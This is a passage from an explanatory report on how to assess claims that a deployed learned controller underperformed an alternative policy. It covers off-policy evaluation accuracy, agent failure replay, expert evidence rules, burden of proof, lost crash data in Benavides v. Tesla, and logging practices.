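Software allows a stronger test, because an analyst can restore an agent to an earlier point, change one action and let it continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that does this, though it was validated only on synthetic cases. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use the method to score diagnoses of 62 failures in a simulated online shop. As a placebo, they also rerun the agent from the same point with its original action. This matters because reruns from a randomly chosen step succeeded 28 percent of the time without any correction.

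The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, proposed corrections that raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo. For five of the 62 failures, no model proposed a correction that worked. Diagnoses of single failures were much less stable than the average scores. When one model diagnosed all 62 failures twice, it chose the same step for 74 percent of them, and the measured benefit for a given failure differed by an average of 21 points between the two runs.

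These reruns provide estimates of the two risks used to calculate the probability of causation. In one failed run, replacing an email near the end led to success in all five reruns, against one in five with the original email. Taken at face value, the risk of failure was 80 percent with the original and zero with the replacement, so the lower bound on the probability of causation is 100 percent. A different correction nine steps earlier led to success in three of five reruns, against none with the original action, which gives a bound of 60 percent. Five reruns are too few for precise figures, but both steps could pass a "more likely than not" test, so showing that one step caused a failure does not rule out other steps as causes.

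The reruns also use fresh chance events, so they measure how often a correction works from that point. Finding out what would have happened in the original run requires the same chance events, which a saved copy of the system may not include. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in 24 saved states of a system whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

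The saved state had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original run. Their test used a fixed script in place of a language model. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, exact replay may be impossible, and the analyst can then use only averages over reruns and the bound they imply.

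## How often such judgements are right when the truth is known

An estimate can pass the earlier checks and still be wrong. To find out how often that happens, researchers need cases where the alternative policy also ran, so they can compare the estimate with the real result. Most such tests use simulators, where running a second policy is easy. A few use live services or large randomised trials.

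### Three measures of error

Absolute error is the distance between a policy's estimated value and its true value. Rank correlation measures how well the estimated order of several policies matches their true order, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the reverse order. A sign error is a mistake about which of two policies is better.

Suppose the controller's true cost is $79.90 per site-day and the old rule's would have been $72.00. One expert estimates $89.90 and $82.00, and another estimates $76.50 and $77.00. The second expert is within $5 on both costs but wrongly concludes that the controller is cheaper, while the first overestimates both by $10 and still ranks them correctly.

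A claim of underperformance is about which of two policies did better, so the most relevant measure is the sign error rate, which is how often a method picks the wrong one. Absolute error includes mistakes that cancel when the two policies are compared, and rank correlation depends on which other policies were in the test. But a court can't use a sign error rate to work out how much money was lost. The rate also means little unless we know how much the policies differed in performance, because any method will be wrong about half the time when two policies are almost equal.

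Many studies report only a rank correlation. For the version called Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the wrong order is exactly (1 − τ)/2 if there are no ties. For the more common Spearman correlation ρ, the share is approximately

1/2 − (1/π) arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6))

if the true and estimated values are jointly normally distributed. A correlation of zero gives 50 percent, as it should.

### Simulated benchmarks

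Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in simulation and ran each alternative policy 10,000 times to get its true value. MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation (FQE) as its model came within 10 percent of the best result most often, in 30 percent of conditions. FQE alone did so in 23.7 percent, and the best of the pure weighting methods in 4.7 percent.

These figures compare the methods with one another, so even the best method in a given condition may have been inaccurate. The tests were also easier than many real cases, because every policy in them had some chance of taking any action. In the published version, Voloshin and colleagues add that tuning a method's settings isn't practical in off-policy evaluation, because there is nothing to check the result against. The same problem arises in judging a deployed controller, so two experts could choose different settings and neither could show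 that theirs were better.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a widely used set of tests covering simulated robots that walk, swim, handle objects or find their way through mazes. The benchmark doesn't supply action probabilities, so methods that need them have to estimate them. Fu and colleagues left them out because many companies can't log them, for example when a system mixes machine learning with hand-written business rules.

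DOPE has two parts. In the more favourable one, the logs cover a wide range of behaviour, and the evaluated policies learned from those same logs. In the more realistic one, the logs come from sources such as human operators or random exploration, and the policies learned separately. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first part and 0.25 in the second. By the formula above, these correlations correspond to roughly 25 percent and 42 percent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

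On some tasks where FQE did badly, it severely overestimated the value of poor policies. An analyst who overestimated an alternative this way would wrongly conclude that the controller had underperformed. A learned simulator tended instead to give every policy a similar value, which could hide a real difference.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have done better on average. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) tests a generative model that joins short simulated stretches into long ones, along with six other methods, on three DOPE tasks and two simpler control problems. Yin and colleagues tested their pretrained simulator on 15 DOPE logs, where its rank correlations averaged about 0.85, which corresponds to roughly 17 percent of pairs in the wrong order. This result isn't directly comparable with the 0.25 above, which averages over all the older methods and includes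 harder tasks.

| Test | Rank correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fu and colleagues, favourable logs, average of all methods | 0.69 | About 25% |
| Fu and colleagues, realistic logs, average of all methods | 0.25 | About 42% |
| Goli and colleagues, new method, worst and best of five tasks | 0.63 and 0.96 | About 28% and 9% |
| Yin and colleagues, new method, worst and best of 15 logs | 0.31 and 0.98 | About 40% and 6% |
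| Ariq and Ahmad, learned simulator, two tasks | 0.80 and 0.96 (Kendall) | 10% and 2% |

A method that does well on average can still do badly on a particular log. The pretrained simulator scored 0.31 on a log of a one-legged hopping robot of medium skill. The same simulator scored 0.81 without pretraining, and a rival method scored 0.94. An analyst with only the log would have had no reliable way to tell that pretraining had made the evaluation worse.

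Older methods could do worse than guessing. In the study by Goli and colleagues, importance sampling had a rank correlation of −0.60 on a pendulum-balancing task, and the policy it rated highest was nearly the worst of the ten. On another task, lengthening the horizon from 128 steps to 1,000 made every method less accurate, and importance sampling fell from the second most accurate of six methods to the second least accurate.

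A method can also estimate the values of policies less accurately than another method but rank the policies better. On a log of a running robot behaving randomly, Yin and colleagues' simulator had an average absolute error of 1,059, against 842 for the rival method, but its rank correlation was 0.94, against 0.76.

Some recent simulators rank policies almost perfectly. *DriftWorld* (2026) reports a test with seven robot policies in which the simulator put only one of the 21 pairs in the wrong order, a sign error rate of about 5 percent. But seven policies is a small sample, and the "real" results came from another simulator, as in all the tests in the table.

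### How easy the comparisons were

Many benchmarks compare policies that range from almost random to expert. An almost random policy is easy to tell from an expert one, so these benchmarks probably understate the error rate when both policies are competent, as is more likely in a dispute.

Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies for each of two simulated robots and compared all 990 pairs per robot in a learned simulator. For the walking robot, the simulator put 4.4 percent of pairs in the wrong order when both policies were snapshots from one training run, and 19.1 percent when they came from runs with different random starting points. A simulator tends to make more similar errors about related policies, so more of the error cancels in a comparison. But this pattern did not hold for the other robot, where errors cancelled slightly less for policies from the same run. A learned controller and a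 hand-written rule are not closely related, so an expert shouldn't assume that a simulator's errors about them will cancel.

For the walking robot, searching more candidates led to a worse choice. When Ariq and Ahmad increased the number of candidates from 8 to 32, the gap between the best policy and the one the simulator ranked highest grew from about 4.7 percent to 8.3 percent of the range of results. This is another form of the comparator-search problem described earlier.

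They also tried to add a guarantee by checking the simulator against a limited number of real runs. Their intervals contained the true difference more than 99 percent of the time. But even with the largest number of checks, the intervals were narrow enough to settle only 13.2 percent of decisions for one robot and none for the other. The simulator's ranking, without a guarantee, was right far more often than so few runs could prove. An expert who insists on a strict guarantee may therefore have to answer "undecided" even when the best guess would usually be correct.

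### When reweighting beat an experiment

Konishi and colleagues found that reweighting one log picked the worse of two similar algorithms in about 9 percent of trials, while an ordinary A/B test, which randomly splits users between two systems, did so in 27 percent. This result needs an explanation because researchers usually judge other methods against A/B tests.

Konishi and colleagues used data from a Chinese video app covering 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. Unusually, the data include how much of every video each user watched, so the researchers could calculate how well any recommendation algorithm would really do. They built two algorithms that favoured different videos, drew simulated logs from them and added random noise to the viewing figures.

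The A/B test estimated each algorithm's performance more precisely than reweighting did, but its two averages came from different users, so their errors were independent. In 20.26 percent of trials, it overestimated the worse algorithm and underestimated the better one by enough to rank them wrongly. Reweighting used the same records for both estimates, so its errors usually went in the same direction, and this happened in only 3.39 percent of trials.

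The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose one policy is truly $2.50 a day better than another:

- **Separate groups:** each estimate has a standard error of $3 and the errors are independent. The difference has a standard error of about $4.24, and the analyst picks the worse policy 28 percent of the time.
- **Shared log:** each estimate has a standard error of $5, but the errors have a correlation of 0.93. The difference has a standard error of about $1.87, and the analyst picks the worse policy 9 percent of the time.

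Conditions in the study were close to ideal for reweighting. The researchers wrote the algorithms, so they knew every action probability exactly. There was no hidden confounder, and no recommendation affected a later one. The two algorithms were also fairly similar. When the algorithms differed more, the weights became very large and reweighting became unstable, while the A/B test was unaffected.

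If both policies have run on comparable cases, an analyst can avoid this instability by using both logs. Konishi and colleagues propose multiplying each outcome by

[π_A(a | x) − π_B(a | x)] / [π_A(a | x) + π_B(a | x)]

where π_A and π_B are the two algorithms' probabilities of taking the logged action. The estimated difference is the average of these products in algorithm A's log plus the average in algorithm B's. The multiplier always lies between −1 and 1. For a pre-cooled hot day in the cold store it would be (0.2 − 1)/(0.2 + 1), or about −0.67, compared with the −4 that the earlier difference estimator uses. In one test, this method needed 100 to 200 records to reduce the sign error rate to 5 percent, while the plain A/B comparison needed 350 to 400.

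The cold-store operator can't simply use this method to combine last summer's log with this summer's, because it assumes that both logs come from the same mix of situations and that each action has the same average outcome in both, as random assignment ensures. The method would suit an operator who had randomly assigned some site-days to the old rule and others to the controller. Sakhi and colleagues developed related estimators that fall back to the ordinary A/B comparison when the two policies have no useful overlap.

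### Checks against live services

Live services provide a more realistic test because nobody controls how users behave. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li et al., 2011) used logs from Yahoo's front page, which had shown randomly chosen articles to some visitors. The estimates for several algorithms agreed well with their click rates when run live. Because the logged articles were chosen at random, the probability of each choice was known, and every article the algorithms could pick had a chance of being shown.

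Ordinary commercial logs are harder to use. Gilotte and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B Testing for Recommender Systems*, compared several estimators with the results of A/B tests on a large product-recommendation system. They found that clipped and self-normalised weights gave an unsatisfactory balance between bias and variance, and developed an estimator that models the bias from clipping.

### Advertising without known probabilities

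Randomised advertising trials show that estimates can be far off when the action probabilities are unknown. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined 15 US trials at Facebook with about 500 million user observations. Each trial randomly kept some users from seeing an advertisement, which revealed its true effect. The researchers then set that control group aside and tried to recover the effect by comparing users who had seen the advertisement with users who could have seen it but hadn't. The estimates often failed to match the trial results, even when the researchers adjusted for many details about the users.

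Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* with 663 trials and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. One method was double machine learning, which is closely related to the doubly robust estimator. The other grouped users by their estimated probability of seeing the advertisement and compared outcomes within each group. The table gives the median estimated increase in each type of outcome.

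| Outcome | Randomised trials | Double machine learning | Grouping by probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method's median estimates were about three to five times too high. One likely reason is that people who spend more time online both see more advertisements and buy more online. The platform's auctions also favour users who seem likely to respond. Adjusting for thousands of recorded details didn't remove these differences.

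Estimates that are too high can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose an advertiser needs a 10 percent increase in purchases to cover the cost of a campaign. If the estimated increase is 24 percent but the true increase is 5 percent, the campaign will look profitable even though it lost money.

Advertising is a hard case because its effects are small compared with the differences between the people who see it and those who don't. A change of controller that cuts a cold store's costs by a third would be easier to detect. But the disputed gap between the controller and the old rule is only about 10 percent of costs, and in the earlier example one unlogged input reversed it.

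### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Doctors, like operators of controllers, have faced the claim that another policy would have done better. Komorowski and colleagues (2018) made it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. From the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions, they learned a policy for choosing doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) every four hours. They then evaluated it on about 79,000 admissions from a separate database. They estimated that its value was reliably higher than that of the doctors' decisions, and found that mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses matched its recommendations.

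The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because even a dangerous rule can have a low death rate among the patients whose treatment matched it. Doctors give large doses of vasopressors mainly to very ill patients, so a rule of never giving the drugs would match the doctors' choices mostly in milder cases, and those patients would usually survive.

The estimate of the policy's value depends on how many admissions in the data match the policy's choices. Three days of treatment contain 18 dosing decisions, one every four hours. If a doctor had an even chance of choosing the recommended dose each time, all 18 would match in about one admission in 262,000, so a dataset of 79,000 admissions would probably not include one. Matches would be more common with shorter stays or with policies that spread their choices over several doses, but the evaluation could still depend on a small share of the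 patients.

In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Gottesman and colleagues (2019) advised readers of such studies to ask what the effective sample size was, whether the software had access to everything that influenced the doctors, and whether it would behave sensibly with future patients.

Later work found that such results can depend on the evaluation setup. In *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*, Zhiyao Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. The apparent performance of learned policies changed considerably with the evaluation measure and with how the researchers defined the problem. In some cases, random policies scored higher than the learned ones.

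None of this proves that the AI Clinician would have done worse than the doctors. The original study had no randomised trial to check its estimate against, so the estimate can't be counted as right or wrong in an error rate. But the later work suggests that an expert who claims an alternative would have beaten a controller should evaluate a random policy and an obviously bad one in the same way. If either also beats the controller, the evaluation is probably faulty.

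### Damages models in court

Researchers can't check a damages model against the truth, as they can with an estimate in a simulator, because no one can observe what would have happened without the alleged wrongdoing. A court's verdict doesn't establish that either. The advertising trials are relevant because they tested methods that adjust for recorded differences between groups, much like the regressions and yardstick comparisons that damages experts use.

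An expert can still run a partial test on a period without wrongful conduct, for which the correct damages are zero. The cold-store operator's expert could fit a cost model to the first half of last summer and use it to predict the second half. The old rule ran throughout, so the estimated loss should be zero. If it is $5 per site-day, the court has good reason to doubt the model's estimate of $7.90 for this summer. Results near zero in several periods would be more reassuring than a single one, because a poor model can pass one test by luck.

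### What a finding is worth

The tests used different tasks and error measures, so the figures below are only rough guides. They are also averages over many comparisons, and a large, precisely estimated difference in a particular case deserves more confidence than a small one.

| Conditions of the log | Typical error in the tests | What a finding of underperformance is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
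| Separate decisions, known action probabilities, similar policies, no hidden confounder | Wrong policy in about 9% of trials | Good evidence of which policy was better, sometimes better than a small experiment |
| The same, but very different policies | Unstable, and can be worse than an A/B test | Depends on the effective sample size and the largest weights |
| Linked decisions, with a wide range of behaviour in the log | About 25% of pairs in the wrong order for older methods, and 2–10% in one recent test | Moderate evidence of which policy was better, but weak evidence of the amount |
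| Linked decisions, with a narrow log or one unlike the alternative | About 42% of pairs in the wrong order for older methods, and 6–40% for one newer method | Little on its own, unless the method has worked on similar logs |
| Unknown action probabilities and likely hidden confounding | Median advertising effects three to five times too high, even with the better method | Weak evidence unless the difference is much larger than the plausible bias |
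| Long treatment sequences, unknown probabilities and few matching records | Unknown for the AI Clinician, because the study had no trial to check against | A reason to run a trial |

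## Reaching a verdict and deciding who bears the doubt

An analyst who has estimated the difference between two policies still has to turn it into a finding. Simply choosing between "worse" and "not worse" won't do, because some logs would look much the same in either case. Three findings are needed:

- **Shown to be worse:** a loss is more likely than not, even after allowing for chance, model error and any plausible hidden confounder.
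- **Not shown:** the log would probably have revealed a loss large enough to matter, but it didn't.
- **The log cannot tell:** the log would look much the same with or without such a loss.

To separate the last two, the parties have to agree in advance how large a loss matters. Suppose they settle on $4 per site-day in the cold-store case, which is about 5 percent of costs.

| State of the log | Controller's estimated extra cost per site-day | Finding |
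| --- | --- | --- |
| True action probabilities stored, good overlap | $7.90 (95% interval $5.00 to $10.80) | Shown to be worse |
| Same log quality, different costs | −$1.00 (−$3.90 to $1.90) | Not shown |
| Probabilities estimated, load readings missing | $7.90 ($5.00 to $10.80), but −$0.50 under a plausible hidden confounder | Cannot tell |
| Controller never pre-cooled | Anywhere from −$36 to $39 | Cannot tell |

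The first and third rows have the same estimate and interval, but their findings differ because stored probabilities account for everything that influenced the software's choice, including readings that nobody saved.

A claimant normally loses whether the finding is "not shown" or "cannot tell", but only "not shown" is a reason to drop the complaint. If the finding is "cannot tell", there is reason to look for other evidence and to ask who was responsible for the state of the log.

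### More likely than not, and 95 percent

Barnes argues that the 5 percent significance level used in science and the "more likely than not" standard used in civil law measure different things. The 5 percent level concerns only sampling error. A result meets it if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5 percent of the time when the two policies are equal. "More likely than not" describes how confident the judge or jury must be in the claim, taking every source of doubt into account. Barnes therefore rejects the common view among judges and lawyers that science has the stricter standard because it seems to accept a 5 percent chance of error and courts a 49 percent chance.

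The two standards can therefore disagree in either direction. Suppose the controller's estimated extra cost is $4.00, with a standard error of $4.00. The 95 percent interval, about −$3.80 to $11.80, includes zero, so the result fails the usual scientific test. But if sampling error were the only source of doubt and nothing else favoured either side, the chance that the controller did worse would be about 84 percent. A court that insisted on an interval excluding zero would demand much more than the civil standard requires.

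In the hidden-load example, by contrast, the estimate of $7.90 was more than five standard errors from zero, yet the controller had actually done slightly better than the old rule.

### Three kinds of doubt

The expert's report should give sampling error, model error and hidden confounding separately. If it combines them into one wide interval, the court cannot tell what would reduce the doubt. Another summer of data, for example, would reduce sampling error but do little about the other two.

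For **sampling error**, it should give the interval and state whether the calculation treats warehouses on the same day as independent. For **model error**, it should give the results from other reasonable models. When a straight-line model and a curved one give opposite answers on whether pre-cooling saves money at 38°C, as they did earlier, a court needs both figures because their average would hide the disagreement.

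For hidden confounding, the report should give both the strength of confounder that would overturn the finding and the strength that is plausible. A judge can't make much of the cold store's breaking point, a Λ of about 3.35, without knowing whether the controller was receiving readings that nobody saved.

### What an opponent needs to rerun the analysis

A court can test an estimate much more easily if the other side can reproduce it and then change one assumption at a time. The expert should hand over:

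- the claim, with the date on which the expert fixed it, and every other alternative, outcome, period and estimator tried
- the original log, an explanation of each column, and the rule for excluding any record
- the controller's software version and settings, and the source of the action probabilities
- the alternative policy as a program that runs on the logged inputs
- the analysis code, software versions and the starting values for any random numbers
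- the largest weights, and the effective sample size for each important condition, such as hot days
- the results of the checks, including the controller's own predicted cost, the estimated loss in a period when the true loss was zero, and the score of a random policy

Some of this may be confidential, but the opponent's expert can still work with it under a court order that restricts who sees it. The expert could not test anything with only a summary of the results.

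### Admissibility under Rule 702

In US federal courts, an expert's opinion must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the party to show that each of these is more likely than not.

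The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh, although the judge was supposed to decide first whether they were met. The damages guide by Allen and colleagues still quotes the older wording, so lawyers should check the rule itself. The law firm Dechert says courts are likely to consult the reference manual containing the guide when they rule on admissibility.

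For off-policy evaluation, the last requirement, reliable application, may be the hardest to meet. The doubly robust estimator is well studied, but an expert who uses it on a log without overlap has not applied it reliably. Allen and colleagues list other grounds for excluding a damages expert, such as too few observations, expertise in the wrong field, or an analysis of a claim that the court has already dismissed. They add that even a failed attempt to exclude an expert can be useful, because it lets the opposing side probe the expert's analysis before trial.

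A judge who finds the method reliable enough under Rule 702 can let the jury hear the estimate, but the jury can still reject it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on AI. The rules are less clear when a party offers AI output, such as a printout of a learned simulator's $82 estimate for the old rule's cost, without an expert. The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence", with an exception for simple scientific instruments, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*.

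Public comments were mixed, and many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. The revised text covers "artificial intelligence" and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

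The draft's explanatory note is useful even though it has no legal force. It tells courts to ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. By that last test, a simulator's excellent scores on walking robots would do little to support its estimate for a cold store.

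The rule may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

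### Moving the burden of proof

The claimant usually has the burden of proof and so loses if the log is inconclusive. Courts sometimes move part of that burden to the defendant.

In *Brotherston v. Putnam Investments* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit considered an investment firm's retirement plan that was full of the firm's own funds. The court held that once employees prove that a fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to act in their interests) breached that duty and that the plan lost money, the fiduciary must prove that the breach did not cause the loss. It saw little sense in making employees guess which investments a careful fiduciary would have chosen. Other appeals courts have disagreed and left employees to prove that the breach caused the loss.

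The rule would be of limited help to a controller's critics. Most suppliers of controllers are not fiduciaries, and the employees still had to show a loss, which they did by comparing the plan with index funds. If a log can't show whether there was a loss, the burden of proof doesn't shift to the supplier, so a cold-store customer would first need an outside benchmark, such as costs at similar warehouses that kept the old control rule.

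Product cases can be easier for claimants. A Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017, and the state's presumption of product defect survived (Rabb, 2026, *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*). But in an ordinary motorcycle accident case, another Florida appeals panel ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors they could infer negligence unless the rider proved otherwise (Law360, *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash*). Who bears the doubt may therefore depend on whether the complaint is about a defect in the controller or about how someone used it.

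### Lost records

Courts can also penalise a party that loses evidence. For lost electronic records, a federal court may act only if the party should have kept them because it was in litigation or expected to be, and did not take reasonable steps to preserve them. This duty does not require perfection, according to Grewal (2016), in *Matthew Enterprise, Inc. v. Chrysler Group LLC*. The federal rule reserves the harshest measures, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, for a party that intended to deprive its opponent of them.

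These measures can decide a case. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a lawsuit by the self-driving company WeRide against its rival AllRide. AllRide had left an automatic deletion setting on, which destroyed the whole company's emails from before mid-March 2019. The judge struck out the defences of AllRide and two individuals and entered default against all three.

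However, these rules concern records that once existed. If a controller never stored its action probabilities, there is no lost record for which a court could penalise anyone.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system through Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

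After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a package of data called a snapshot. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) reports that the car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy, leaving Tesla with the only one. The article is highly critical and relies on another outlet's reading of the trial transcripts.

Tesla maintained throughout the pretrial exchange of evidence that it had never received the complete snapshot, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) wrote that the company did have it. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had found the data on a chip from the car. Techdirt calls Tesla's conduct deliberate. According to Law360, a Tesla software manager testified that someone had probably deleted or moved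 the data by accident, though he could not explain how. On either account, the plaintiffs depended on the company they were suing for a record of what its system had done.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards as $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and in July several business groups asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). They object, among other things, to a duty to adopt safety features that are not industry standard.

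The 33 percent is a share of responsibility, not a probability of causation. The plaintiffs said Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, so their alternative was a car that would have refused to engage it there. The snapshot could show the car's speed and whether Autopilot was on, but not whether McGee would have reached for his phone if Autopilot had been off.

Tesla also faced sanctions in a different Florida case. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that a judge found in October 2025 that the company had wilfully disregarded two 2023 orders to hand over evidence. Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of test documents in July 2025.

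### European liability and logging law

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

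The directive wouldn't help the cold-store operator, because it doesn't cover a business's higher electricity bills. It could help someone who got ill from spoiled food. Even then, the test is whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, so showing that another policy would have done slightly better on average might not be enough.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and it requires the companies that supply and use those systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary cold-store controller would probably not count as high-risk.

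Neither law requires anyone to keep action probabilities. The AI Act requires records that help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working, and a log can do both without showing how likely the system was to act differently. Six months is also short for a dispute, since a claimant under the directive has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. An operator who kept records for only six months would have lost last summer's log before this summer's began.

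### Should the operator bear the doubt?

The strongest argument for making the operator bear the doubt is that the operator decides what the controller records. A customer whose produce spoiled can't add a missing column to the log afterwards. If uninformative logs protect the operator, it has a financial reason to keep them that way. Making it bear the doubt would instead give it a financial reason to record more, which usually costs little.

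One objection to ruling against the operator when the logs can't settle the question is that it may produce more wrong verdicts. Suppose 20 percent of the controllers in such cases did worse than the alternative. Always ruling against the claimant would be wrong in 20 percent of these cases, while always ruling against the operator would be wrong in 80 percent. Ruling against the operator might still be worthwhile if it led to much better logs, but most of the operators who lost in the meantime would have done nothing wrong.

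A claimant can also create the doubt by choosing an unusual alternative. No controller tries every action in every situation, so there is always some policy that no one can evaluate from its log. Many controllers are deterministic for good reasons, including safety, and an operator shouldn't have to experiment with customers' goods to protect itself in court.

It is probably fairest for the operator to bear the doubt only for gaps in the record that it could easily have prevented, such as unsaved inputs, unrecorded probabilities and deleted software versions. The claimant should bear the doubt that comes from a lack of overlap between the two policies, unless the operator had agreed to test the alternative or had a legal duty to do so.

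### What to arrange before deployment

Recording probabilities takes little space. A plant with 50 sensor readings and 12 commands every five minutes, like those in the Google cooling study, would log about 52 megabytes a year at eight bytes per number. Storing the probability of each set of commands would add less than one megabyte. Most of the effort is engineering time, especially when hand-written rules can change what the learned part of the controller proposes. The log must record the probability of the final action, after those rules have run.

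Random choices have a greater downside, so it matters which actions the operator randomizes over. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommendation system with 10,000 possible actions. They created one log by choosing randomly among all of them and another by choosing among ten that looked promising. An evaluation using 1,000 records from the second log was as accurate as one using 100,000 from the first. The alternative policy in that test also chose among the ten best actions, which made concentrating the log on them especially effective.

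For a known alternative π and outcomes that are either success or failure, they show that plain importance weighting is most precise when the logging policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

π(a | x) √μ(a, x)

where μ is the action's chance of success. Suppose an alternative takes a good action, which succeeds 90 percent of the time, on 10 percent of occasions, and otherwise takes a poor one, which succeeds 10 percent of the time. The best logging policy takes the good action 25 percent of the time. It gives a more precise estimate than running the alternative itself would, and better results for users while it runs. If the alternative is deterministic, the formula gives the alternative itself. If nobody knows which alternative will matter or how well any action works, choosing uniformly at random is the safest option statistically, but users get many bad choices. These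 results cover only decisions that stand alone.

The cold store's old rule is deterministic, so the best test is to run it on some randomly chosen site-days. Suppose the controller would otherwise never pre-cool. Running the old rule on a random fifth of the 300 hot site-days would pre-cool 60 of them, enough to estimate the saving per hot day with a standard error of about $5.80. Pre-cooling on a random fifth of all site-days would also cover 60 hot ones, but it would add 140 mild ones. At $10 extra each, the mild days would cost $1,400 without helping to evaluate the old rule, which never pre-cools on mild days.

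A share of only 2 percent of hot days would be too small, because it would give six trials and a standard error of about $16.50, too large to detect a $30 saving reliably. Nobody knows beforehand what the trials will cost. If pre-cooling had cost $30 more per hot day, the 60 trials would have cost $1,800. If stored cold affects the next day's bill, the operator should randomly assign whole weeks instead of single days, which means fewer independent trials.

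**Stored model versions** let an analyst replay the controller and work out what a corrected version would have done. The operator must keep the settings, supporting software and random-number state along with the model, and make sure the old version still runs. If the model belongs to an outside provider, the operator needs a contract that guarantees access for as long as someone could bring a claim.

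**Independent custody** protects the log from loss and suspicion. The cheapest form is to send a third party a hash of each day's file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can expose later tampering, but it can't restore a deleted log. A full copy can, but it requires storage fees, security checks and giving an outsider access to trade secrets and possibly customers' personal data. In *Benavides*, a hash sent to a third party on the day of the crash could have shown that the snapshot existed, but the plaintiffs would have needed a full copy to see what was in it.
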